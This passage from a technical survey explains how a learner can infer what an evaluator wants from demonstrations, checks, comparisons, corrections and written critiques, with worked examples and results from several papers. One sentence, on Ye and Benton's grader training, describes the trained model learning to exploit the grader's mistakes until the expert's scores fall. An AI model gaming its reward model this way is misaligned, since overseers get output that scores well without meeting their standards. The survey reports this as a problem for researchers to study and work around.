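With n questions, the diagram example has 2ⁿ lenient targets and one strict target, so log₂ N is about n. The doubling method's guarantee then allows roughly one mistake per question, which is no use for new questions, and with infinitely many questions there is no guarantee. But if the learner knew that the pattern was one of 1,000 possibilities, the class would have only 1,001 targets. The doubling method would then make at most nine mistakes, even with a million questions and an evaluator who never writes in plain text. In the topic-and-audience example, the evaluator's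 favourites affect which replies are correct only on the special topic and for the special audience, so log₂ N is about 212. But the example needs more topics and audiences as ε shrinks to force on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, and log N then grows in proportion to 1/ε. The doubling method's guarantee of log N/ε therefore also grows as 1/ε², so the two results are consistent.

The finite guarantee suits language models better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the number of correct answers, whereas a bound of 1/ε^ℓ is meaningless if a prompt has millions of them. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, without a fixed limit on ℓ, no dimension of the usual kind can separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

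However, log N can be enormous too. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating each setting of a neural network that scores answers as a candidate rule. If the network has a billion 32-bit parameters, log₂ N could be as high as 32 billion. A direct implementation would also have to store a separate weight for every setting, so the method so far proves that few demonstrations can be enough, but it isn't a practical replacement for fine-tuning.

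### When no candidate is exactly right

Everything so far assumes that the true target is in the hypothesis class. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) drops this assumption. In each round, the learner answers one prompt. The evaluator then says whether that answer was correct and also demonstrates a correct answer, which is richer feedback than the check alone. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number of rounds in which the best candidate's set of answers differed from the true set.

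Their example has a single prompt, three possible answers and three candidates, each of which accepts a different pair. If one of the candidates is true, a good learner makes at most one mistake with any of the three forms of feedback. The results diverge once the true set can change from round to round:

| Feedback in each round | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | at least T/9 |
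| One correct answer, plus a verdict on the learner's own | at most on the order of √(T log T) |
| Full set | at most 1.6 |

The first row follows from a simple example. Over 900 rounds, the learner must give at least one of the three answers 300 or more times, which we can call answer 1. In each round, the demonstration is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Only 1 is correct when the demonstration is 1, and both 2 and 3 are correct otherwise. The candidate that accepts 2 and 3 therefore has the wrong set in about 300 rounds. Answer 1 is wrong two-thirds of the time and each of the other answers is wrong one-third of the time, so the learner makes at least 400 mistakes on average. It can't tell which answer to avoid, because the same demonstrations would appear if 2 or 3 were the bad choice.

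The added verdict would show the learner that answer 1 keeps failing. Pour and colleagues prove that, for every class with a finite mistake bound and finitely many possible answers, regret with this feedback grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The excess mistakes per round therefore shrink towards zero. The constant in the last row applies only to this class and some others. When every prompt has one correct answer, regret can grow with √T even under full feedback.

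This matters for human feedback because an evaluator's standards are unlikely to match any candidate exactly. Demonstrations alone may then leave a permanent error that a verdict on the learner's own answers would remove. However, the benchmark is strict, since it counts a candidate as wrong if its set differs at all from the true one.

### Learners that may give several answers

A learner can also avoid the ambiguity by giving more than one answer. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) let the learner give k answers to each prompt, count only the best one, and compare it with the single answer of an evaluator who may make any number of mistakes.

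Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, only one of which is correct, and the evaluator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer and has to come within one percentage point of her success rate must work out which answer she gives more often. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. If the learner may give two answers, it needs no demonstrations because it can give both.

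Chakraborty and Ma prove that the advantage is general. The number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε² with one answer, but grows only as 1/ε with two or more. Using k answers also reduces the factor that depends on the number of candidate rewards, N, from log N to log N/log k, so going from two answers to 16 divides it by four. This second reduction can disappear if the learner has to match the evaluator under every candidate reward at once, but the first remains.

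In the diagram example, any two of the three replies include an acceptable one, so a learner that may give two never fails. But somebody still has to pick the acceptable one, unless a program can test the replies. Without such a program, the evaluator has to check a reply or compare the two each time she uses the system, instead of once during training.

### When a check is worth many demonstrations

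A check is most valuable when the demonstrations fit several targets that require different answers, and the learner can propose an answer that is correct under some of those targets and wrong under others. Suppose every explanation the evaluator writes ends with a friendly closing remark. The learner can't tell whether she requires the remark or just likes writing it, and more explanations with the same ending won't help. It can find out by proposing an otherwise good answer without the remark and having her check it.

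Checks are a poor way to find a first correct answer. If only one of 1,024 answers is correct and the learner has no idea which, a check on a guess carries about 0.01 bits, while a demonstration carries all 10. Accordingly, the guarantees that Hanneke and colleagues prove for checks grow in proportion to the number of possible answers. One demonstration of a mathematical proof can supply what no realistic number of checks on guesses would find. Checks become useful once the learner can produce plausible answers, as a pretrained language model often can.

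They also have to be right, because the learner in the diagram example relies entirely on one verdict. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a plain-text reply under a lenient target, the learner will use diagrams from then on and be wrong on about half of all questions. If she wrongly accepts one under the strict target, it will answer in plain text and be wrong on all of them.

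## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

A demonstration carries far more information if the learner can assume the evaluator chose it as her best option. The guarantees in the last section hold however she chooses among correct answers, so a demonstration there is not evidence against the answers she left out. Researchers in reward learning usually assume that she tries to pick the behaviour with the highest reward. Her choice is then evidence against every alternative she passed over, and the learner can treat demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as answers to the same kind of question.

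Most of this research concerns robots and simulated agents that act over many steps. An agent's environment consists of a set of states and rules for what each action leads to. The sequence of states and actions the agent goes through is called a trajectory. A language model's answer is also a trajectory, with the prompt as its starting state.

### Feedback as a choice among options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats feedback as a choice from a set of options C. It adds a grounding ψ that maps each option to a trajectory, because a reward function can score a robot's trajectory but not the press of a stop button.

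| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every change she could have made to the agent's trajectory | The trajectory after the change |
| Emergency stop | Stop the agent, or let it continue | Staying put from then on, or the rest of the plan |
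| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | A random trajectory that obeys the instruction |

The probability that she chooses option c is then

P(c) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / (sum of e^(β r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C)

where β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

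The options an evaluator chose from can change what her feedback means. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but if she had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so. A learner that considers the instructions she didn't give can infer this. But nobody observes the options behind a demonstration or an instruction. If the controls prevented her from demonstrating a better path, a learner that thinks the path was available will wrongly conclude that she disliked it.

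If she chooses perfectly, the formula reduces to a set of inequalities, r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every other option c′. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the trajectory. Each inequality then says that

weights · (features of the chosen trajectory − features of the rejected one) ≥ 0

which cuts the space of possible weights in two along a line or plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality so far form the feasible region. A comparison adds one inequality, and a demonstration adds one for each alternative.

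### Three routes across a room

Suppose a robot can cross a room by three routes. Its reward is f for each square of bare floor it steps on and g for each square of rug. The evaluator's true weights, which the robot doesn't know, are f = −1 and g = −4.

| Route | Floor squares | Rug squares | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | −7 |

Each candidate pair of weights is a point on a plane. Doubling both weights changes none of her choices, so the learner can find only the point's direction from the origin. At the start, all 360 degrees are possible.

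If she compares A and B and picks B, the learner infers that 5f ≥ 2f + g, or g ≤ 3f. This leaves a 180-degree range of weights, including some under which the robot should step on as much floor as possible.

If she demonstrates B, the learner also infers that B is at least as good as C, so 5f ≥ 7f and f can't be positive. The feasible region shrinks to a wedge of 18 degrees, in which a rug square is at least three times as bad as a floor square. A rug square could still be a hundred times as bad, and demonstrating B again won't rule that out.

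Comparing A with C gives the missing limit. She prefers A, so 2f + g ≥ 7f, which means a rug square is at most five times as bad as a floor square. The wedge is now 7 degrees wide. Neither A nor C is the best route, so she would never demonstrate either, and no demonstration in this room could have shown which of them she prefers.

A correction can carry as little information as a comparison or as much as a demonstration. If a robot starts on trajectory A and a person moves it to B, the learner can infer at least that B is better than A. It can infer that B is also better than C only if it assumes that the person could have moved the robot to C.

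### Choosing demonstrations by set cover

A teacher who knows the true weights can look for the fewest demonstrations that convey them. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a set-cover problem, in which one has to cover a list of items using as few of the available sets as possible. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations.) Their method has four steps:

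1. Find the best action in every state, and write down the inequalities that make it at least as good as each alternative.
2. Drop every inequality that follows from the others.
3. Work out which of the remaining inequalities each possible demonstration implies.
4. Pick the demonstration that implies the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

The aim is to convey everything the best behaviour implies about the weights, which is usually less information than the weights contain. In the room, a teacher could stop after demonstrating B, because B is the best route for every reward left in the 18-degree wedge (edges aside).

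Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. Brown and Niekum give an example with a grid of six cells, each white or grey. One demonstration shows that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the best path avoids the grey cell, conveys everything that the full set of best actions would.

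On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the method needed an average of 17 demonstrated actions, after which the learner chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which picked demonstrations to shrink the volume of the feasible region, stopped after five to eight actions and left the learner choosing wrongly in 19–31% of states. Volume can be misleading because a region with zero volume can still contain many different rewards. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in one state, the inequalities force their rewards to be equal. This reduces the feasible region's volume to zero, but with eight weights, many different rewards can still fit the demonstrations.

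Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, apply the same geometry to a learner that imitates actions directly. In their example, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, and the learner must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two demonstrations are enough to teach this rule if the learner scores each slot by a weighted sum of its position and its number of edges. For example, the teacher can first pick the right-hand one of two equal diamonds, which shows that position counts. She can then pick a diamond in the first slot over a diamond in the last slot that has one edge fewer, which shows that one edge outweighs any difference in position.

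Finding the smallest set of demonstrations is NP-hard, as Bharti and colleagues prove, so these methods find a good approximation instead. The reduction in demonstrations also depends on the weighted sum. Without it, two boards would provide little information about the other 15,622.

### Five queries or unlimited queries

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the feasible regions that four forms of feedback leave when the evaluator makes no mistakes. They used a small gridworld with two reward weights. After five random queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

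The three-route room shows why the order of the feedback types changes with the amount of feedback. One demonstration of B narrowed down the reward more than one comparison did, but all possible comparisons together narrowed it down more than any number of demonstrations.

Comparisons may need more than 20 queries to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues also measured the region for budgets from one to 20 queries, averaging over 100 random samples each time. Demonstrations had the smallest region at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more queries. They describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but this did not happen within the budgets they measured.

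The comparisons probably gave less information because they were chosen at random. With two weights, n comparisons fixed in advance divide the circle of possible directions into at most 2n wedges, so five comparisons give at most ten. A learner that chooses each comparison based on earlier answers could halve the remaining wedge each time, if the environment contains suitable pairs of trajectories.

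The budget is also measured in queries rather than time. In a single demonstration, the evaluator supplies an action at every step, and the learner contrasts each action with its alternatives. Giving a demonstration may well take her longer than picking one of two trajectories, so the form of feedback that yields the smallest region per query doesn't necessarily have the highest oversight bandwidth.

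Larian and colleagues support the unlimited-data ranking with three propositions that comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of possible weights than demonstrations, corrections or stops. Every inequality from the other forms also results from some comparison, so a learner with all comparisons can't be worse off. To show that the region is strictly smaller, they assume that at least one comparison rules out weights that the other form leaves possible. Whether that holds depends on the environment.

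The assumption is easy to meet when comparisons are set against demonstrations, because it requires only two imperfect trajectories that the demonstrations don't rank, such as A and C. It is much harder to meet when they are set against corrections. A correction and the trajectory it replaces start from the same state, so unlimited corrections already rank all trajectories from that state. Comparisons can add information only if they compare trajectories that start from different states.

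For an assistant, these would be comparisons across prompts, which ordinary preference data doesn't include. Without them, unlimited comparisons are no more informative than unlimited corrections under this model, though comparisons still have an advantage over demonstrations.

### Why one environment isn't enough

Even the complete order of the three routes shows only that a rug square is between three and five times as bad as a bare floor square. Narrowing that range requires feedback about a different room. If the choice there is between two rug squares and seven floor squares, the evaluator will choose the floor, and the learner can infer that a rug square is at least 3.5 times as bad.

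Larian and colleagues prove a stronger result about features whose weights cannot be learned from one environment. If the reward also has a weight for stairs but the room has no stairs, the learner can change that weight by any amount without changing the reward of any route. The same problem arises if every route crosses exactly one doorway, because the doorway adds the same amount to each route's reward and cancels out of every comparison. In general, feedback reveals only the part of the weights that affects reward differences between possible trajectories. If trajectories in a second environment have feature differences in a new direction, some set of weights will fit all possible feedback from the first environment but order two trajectories wrongly in the second.

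To see how common such ambiguity is, they sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid with two kinds of cell and computed the region left by all the best demonstrations. The region was a thin wedge in some layouts and a very wide one in others. They take this as confirmation of the theorem, but in most of these layouts both features probably vary between routes. If so, the ambiguity is the milder kind, like the range for the rug, and comparisons might have removed some of it.

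Their teaching method extends set cover to several environments. It first picks environments that together make all the useful inequalities available, then picks queries within them. They ran it on two families of 50 environments, holding out ten in each family for testing, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They measured regret, here meaning the true reward the agent loses by following the inferred reward.

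In ordinary gridworlds, the method had zero regret on the held-out environments with each of the four forms of feedback, and in grids with lava, regret was close to zero. Spreading the same number of queries at random left more regret in every case. Random teaching used slightly more environments on average (6.2 against 4.9 for demonstrations, and 7.6 against 6.9 for comparisons), so the gain came from better choices, not wider coverage. However, the teacher has to know the true reward, as in Brown and Niekum's method.

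The usual ranking also did not hold in the lava grids, where emergency stops did better than comparisons when queries were random. The evaluator stops the agent just before it enters the lava, and lava dominates the true reward. Two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons gave little information about lava's weight in the reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose environments from a fixed set when demonstrations are expensive. Earlier work on noisy experts showed that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing only one. Demonstrations in a new environment may therefore reveal more about the reward than further demonstrations in the old one.

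### What unlimited data leaves open

So far, a few shared weights have determined the whole reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) instead allow each step (a state, an action and the next state) to have its own reward. They then ask which rewards would produce exactly the same data, so that even infinite data couldn't distinguish them.

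Two kinds of reward change are especially hard to detect. The first is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ close to 1, this is like giving a robot five points for entering the kitchen and taking them back when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they never change which action is best.

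The second is redistribution of reward among the possible results of one action. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and −10 for the two floors have the same average as rewards of 0 and 0. An evaluator deciding whether to take the lift will act the same way under both, so her demonstrations can't distinguish between the two.

| Unlimited data from one environment | What stays undetermined |
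|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states she visits |
| Demonstrations with noise of known form | Shaping, redistribution, and the reward of steps the agent can never reach |
| Exact total reward of each full trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, and unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of full trajectories, noise of known form | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and unreachable steps |
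| Comparisons of parts of trajectories, noise of known form | Only the reward of impossible steps |
| Perfect comparisons of parts of trajectories | Impossible steps, the unit of the scale, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than perfect ones if the learner has many answers on each pair and knows the form of the noise, because it can then use the win rates to estimate how much the two options differ in reward. If the comparisons are between parts of trajectories, the learner can also find the reward's zero point by comparing a single step with no step.

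The ambiguity is often harmless. If the agent will act in the same environment and only needs the best behaviour, every source in the table except the last is sufficient. Perfect comparisons can fail when actions have uncertain results, because a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

The same ambiguity can be disastrous in a new environment. If the lift in the next building always goes to the second floor, one of the two rewards gives −10 for taking it and the other gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained for every action whose results have changed. Comparisons would help, because the evaluator could compare a trip that ended on the first floor with one that ended on the second.

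This theorem requires rewards that depend on where an action leads and can differ freely from one step to the next. Shared features, as in the rug example, remove much of the problem because evidence from one place applies elsewhere. But the learner has to be right about the features, and data from the first environment may not reveal a mistake.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other doesn't. They too suggest collecting data from several environments, though, because most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

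### Choosing which form to ask for

The likelihood has the same form for every type of feedback, so a learner can combine different types by multiplying their likelihoods, as long as the answers are conditionally independent given the reward. It can also calculate the expected information from each possible query and choose the most informative one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* adds that this calculation can account for the evaluator's time, and the learner would then be maximising something close to oversight bandwidth.

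In the paper's experiment, demonstrations were the better choice at first and comparisons were better later. The experiment used eight gridworlds, four for learning and four for testing, in which the reward depended on each cell's red, green and blue values. The learner made ten queries, each time choosing the one it expected to leave the smallest feasible region. Results were averaged over 50 true rewards. A learner that could use both types of feedback ended with less regret than one that used only demonstrations, and it reached that level in fewer queries than one that used only comparisons.

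Comparisons became the better choice within ten queries here, but in Larian and colleagues' experiment they were still the worse choice after 20. The experiments differ in both their environments and how they chose queries, and selecting comparisons for their information should make them the better choice sooner.

Both experiments assumed an evaluator who makes no mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, varied β and found that demonstrations gave the most information when β was high and comparisons gave the most when it was low. This happened even though demonstrations and comparisons had the same β.

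The room shows how noise affects a demonstration. At β = 5, the evaluator demonstrates B more than 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, she chooses B 37% of the time, A 33% and C 30%, so her choice reveals very little. In a realistic environment, an evaluator this noisy would choose almost at random from an enormous number of trajectories, many of them irrelevant to what the learner needs to know. Comparisons are noisy too, but the learner can at least pick two options that would settle an important question.

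This undermines the simple rule of collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later. If demonstrations are hard to give, comparisons may be the better choice from the start.

The learner also has to estimate β, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly picks A over B. Under the true weights, this choice has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes β = 1 and 0.7% if it assumes β = 5. A learner that treats her choices as perfect permanently rules out the true weights. If the evaluator is perfect and the learner assumes too low a β, the true reward still fits her answers as well as any other, but the learner is less certain than it could be.

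Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring β by first asking people to pursue a known reward. In simulations, this helped even when the simulated people's errors followed a different pattern, such as giving too little weight to the future, but it didn't help when they were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, especially when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study shows that calibration can matter, but it was too small, and its controls too unusual, to establish how much calibration usually matters.

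### Six forms of feedback in simulation

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested more forms of feedback on harder tasks. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. For each form, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 items and then trained an agent on its predictions.

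Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other forms of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions were also less affected by noise than ratings and comparisons were.

The simulated descriptions, however, were unusually informative. The program grouped similar states and actions into clusters and gave the learner the average true reward of each cluster. A person who says "sharp turns are bad" doesn't supply such a number, and she would have to supply one 10,000 times. The success of descriptions therefore shows that information about features helps a learner, but not that people can easily provide it.

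A more accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a better agent. For a humanoid robot, some agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward. For a four-legged robot, the agents did worse than expected even though the correlation was high. The ambiguity Skalse and colleagues describe could explain part of this, because two very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. The size of a feasible region, or the number of bits of information about the reward, can therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will act.

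Metz and colleagues combined all six forms by averaging the predictions of the six reward models, with mixed results. In one running task, the combination matched the best single form, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. Averaging treats the predictions as six estimates of the same number, whereas multiplying likelihoods lets each form rule out the rewards it provides the strongest evidence against. They also tried giving more weight to the models that seemed more certain, and preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset of forms works better than all six together.

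## Critiques that locate or repair an error

A critique can identify what the learner should change in an answer, whereas a rejection, a score or a preference for another answer does not. When an answer has many parts, this may save an enormous number of tries. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a multi-step reasoning problem.

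### Five steps with ten options each

Suppose a problem has one correct solution of L steps, and the learner picks each step from s options. It submits a complete solution, gets feedback and tries again. With L = 5 and s = 10, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible solutions, so identifying the correct one takes about 16.6 bits of information.

If the evaluator says only whether the whole solution is right, each failure rules out just one of the 100,000 candidates, so the learner needs about 50,000 tries on average and may need 100,000. A random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so the verdict on it carries about 0.0002 bits on average.

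Suppose a solution has five steps, each with ten options, only one of which is correct. If a reviewer points to the first wrong step, the learner can keep the steps before it and replace that one. Each step can fail at most nine times, so the learner fails at most 45 times, and 22.5 times on average. If the reviewer also repairs the step she points to, the learner fails at most five times. If she demonstrates the whole solution, the learner knows the answer after one try.

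| Feedback after each try | Order of growth | Size for L = 5, s = 10 | Most failures | Bits from a random first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | sᴸ | 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | s × L | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Demonstration of every step | constant | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

Identifying the first error in a five-step solution can convey at most 2.6 bits, less than a ten-point score, because there are only six possible answers (one of the five steps, or no error). The evaluator could even give the error's position as a score by counting the steps before it. Locating the error helps because solutions that fail at different steps get different answers, whereas nearly all of them would get the same pass/fail verdict.

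Reporting the position of the first mistake may take a reviewer almost no extra time. She has to find a mistake to reject a solution, and if she reads from the beginning, she already knows where the first one is. Reporting its position makes her response to a random first try nearly 2,900 times as informative. If she has an answer key, though, she can reject a wrong final answer in seconds, but would have to read the working to find out where it went wrong. Repairing the step may also take much longer, because she can see that a step doesn't follow without knowing what should replace it.

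She could instead mark every wrong step. The learner could then search all five positions at once and would fail at most nine times. But she would have to read each solution to the end, and a step that builds on an earlier mistake may be neither right nor wrong by itself. If every step had only two options, marking the wrong steps would be as good as a demonstration, because the learner could switch each one to the other option. Xu and colleagues give this as a second example of an exponential saving.

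Most real problems have several correct solutions, and a step can be sound without making progress toward any of them. In that case, there is no first error to point to.

### Measuring what text reveals about reward

Critiques are free-form text rather than choices from a fixed list, so Xu and colleagues need a way to measure what any piece of text reveals. In their model, the learner takes an action a (such as submitting a solution), receives feedback o in words, and never observes the reward. Each candidate target η determines a reward function r_η and how the evaluator would tend to respond to each action.

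A hypothesis verifier checks each candidate η against the text feedback and assigns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the two are consistent and positive if they aren't. A consistent candidate may still be false. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads and hears that the guess was correct. The verifier can rule out 0, but not 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner instead hears that the guess was wrong and that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier can use the remark about tails to narrow the candidates further.

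The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. **Known reward mapping.** The true target is among the candidates, and the learner can work out what reward each candidate assigns to any action.
2. **Access to a verifier.** The learner can check any candidate against any feedback.
3. **Unbiased feedback.** On average, the true target fits the feedback at least as well as any other candidate does.

A language model can approximate the reward mapping and the verifier. Unbiased feedback is harder to guarantee with human evaluators. Occasional errors are harmless if they cancel out, but a consistent misconception violates the assumption that feedback is unbiased.

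The standard measure of how hard it is to learn from rewards is the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. An action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, within a tolerance ε, if any two candidate reward functions r and r′ that satisfy

(r(a₁) − r′(a₁))² + … + (r(aₙ) − r′(aₙ))² ≤ ε²

also satisfy |r(a) − r′(a)| ≤ ε. In other words, candidates that nearly agree on everything the learner has tried must nearly agree on a as well, so trying a can't teach it much. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. It counts how many times in a row a new try could still surprise the learner.

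The transfer eluder dimension replaces the differences in reward on past actions with the verifier's losses. Take two candidates, η and η′, and imagine that η′ is true. For each past action aᵢ, let ℓᵢ be the average loss of η on the feedback that η′ would produce, and let mᵢ be the lowest average loss that any candidate could achieve on it. The new action a then depends on the earlier ones if any two candidates with

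(ℓ₁ − m₁) + … + (ℓₙ − mₙ) ≤ ε²

also satisfy |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. The sum measures whether the text can tell the two candidates apart, and the second condition measures whether the remaining doubt matters for reward. The sizes in the table above are the orders of magnitude of this dimension.

Feedback discriminates between rewards if, for some constant C, whenever two candidates give an action different rewards, the excess loss of the false one is at least the squared difference divided by C. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension (with losses multiplied by C) is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension. By this measure, learning from such text is therefore no harder than learning from the rewards themselves. If the text couldn't separate two candidates on the earlier actions, their rewards for those actions must also have been close, so any sequence of actions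 that keeps surprising a learner who sees text would also surprise one who sees rewards.

Some critiques don't meet this condition. If the target is correctness and the evaluator comments only on style, her critiques can be long and accurate but still not show which answers are right.

Xu and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HELiX, which repeats three steps:

1. Keep every candidate whose total verifier loss is close to the lowest so far.
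2. If one action is best under all of these candidates, take it.
3. Otherwise, take the action that has the highest reward under any of them.

After T tries, its regret (the total reward it has lost by not always taking the best action) is at most on the order of

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

leaving out logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidates that differ noticeably and d is the transfer eluder dimension. The average loss per try therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. By this bound, making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many tries. If the verifier's loss is the squared error of a predicted reward, the bound grows with √T instead, and 100 times as many tries are enough.

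In a test on Battleship and Minesweeper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed three hypotheses per turn and scored an action under each. It earned more reward than when it followed a single line of reasoning, but used about four times as many tokens. The feedback came from the games, so the test evaluated the search method and not human critiques.

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees fast learning, but as Xu and colleagues point out, the dimension isn't a lower bound on the number of tries a learner needs. For example, the evaluator might name the best action straight away, while the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The dimension is then infinite, because the learner never finds out those rewards, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step.

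### Explanations that name a feature

A critique can also explain an error by contrasting the example with another one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that labels each new example and cites an earlier one as its reason. If the label is wrong, the evaluator corrects it and names a feature that the new example has and the cited one lacks. For instance, if the learner calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier picture of a zebra, the evaluator might reply that it is a horse because it has no stripes.

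Suppose 1,024 yes-or-no features describe an assistant's answers, and the evaluator rejects every answer that has one particular feature, such as condescension. With labels alone, a learner can make ten mistakes if the examples are difficult enough. With explanations, it makes at most one. It predicts that every answer is acceptable and cites an answer with none of the features. The first time it is wrong, the evaluator names condescension, which is the whole rule. Naming one of 1,024 features can carry 10 bits. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that with infinitely many features, a learner given only labels can keep making mistakes forever, while explanations still limit it to one mistake.

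The result depends on the evaluator naming the feature that decides the label. She could truthfully name a different feature, such as length, if the condescending answer is also longer than the one the learner cited. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if each explanation only singles out the new example ("this is the answer about the seasons"), the learner must make as many mistakes as with labels alone. The information an explanation adds to the label can therefore range from none to enough to identify the whole target.

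Suppose there are R kinds of unacceptable answer, each a combination of at most M features. In a model of this kind, Bar Oz and colleagues prove a limit of R × M mistakes. Five kinds with three features each would therefore lead to at most 15 mistakes, however many other features exist. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) had already proved limits that don't depend on the number of features, even when the annotator is imperfect.

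All these results assume that the learner can recognise the features the evaluator names. This requirement was hard to meet when someone had to program each feature. A language model can already recognise features such as condescension, though it may not understand them exactly as the evaluator does.

### Training a grader on written critiques

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges methods of training on critiques by how much they compress the text, from using the full critique to reducing it to a single number. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, assume that critiques are available only during training. One of their two methods trains the model to write on its first attempt what it would have written after a critique, and the other also trains it to predict the critique.

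Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ask how many outputs an expert has to read. They use the expert's critiques to train a grader, a cheaper model that serves as the reward model. Training against the grader works until the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes and the expert's opinion of the outputs starts to fall. The expert then critiques fresh outputs, the grader learns from these critiques, and training continues.

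The experiments tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an alignment research proposal. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. For each output, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The scores were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4–5 points when Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly.

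To find the best achievable performance, Ye and Benton first trained both models directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of this gain each method recovered and how many fewer outputs the expert had to grade.

| How the grader used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
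|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Followed a rubric based on critiques | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics did no better than an uninstructed grader on the research plans, so the high efficiency in that cell means little. The fine-tuning result is stronger because fine-tuning recovered most or all of the gain on both tasks.

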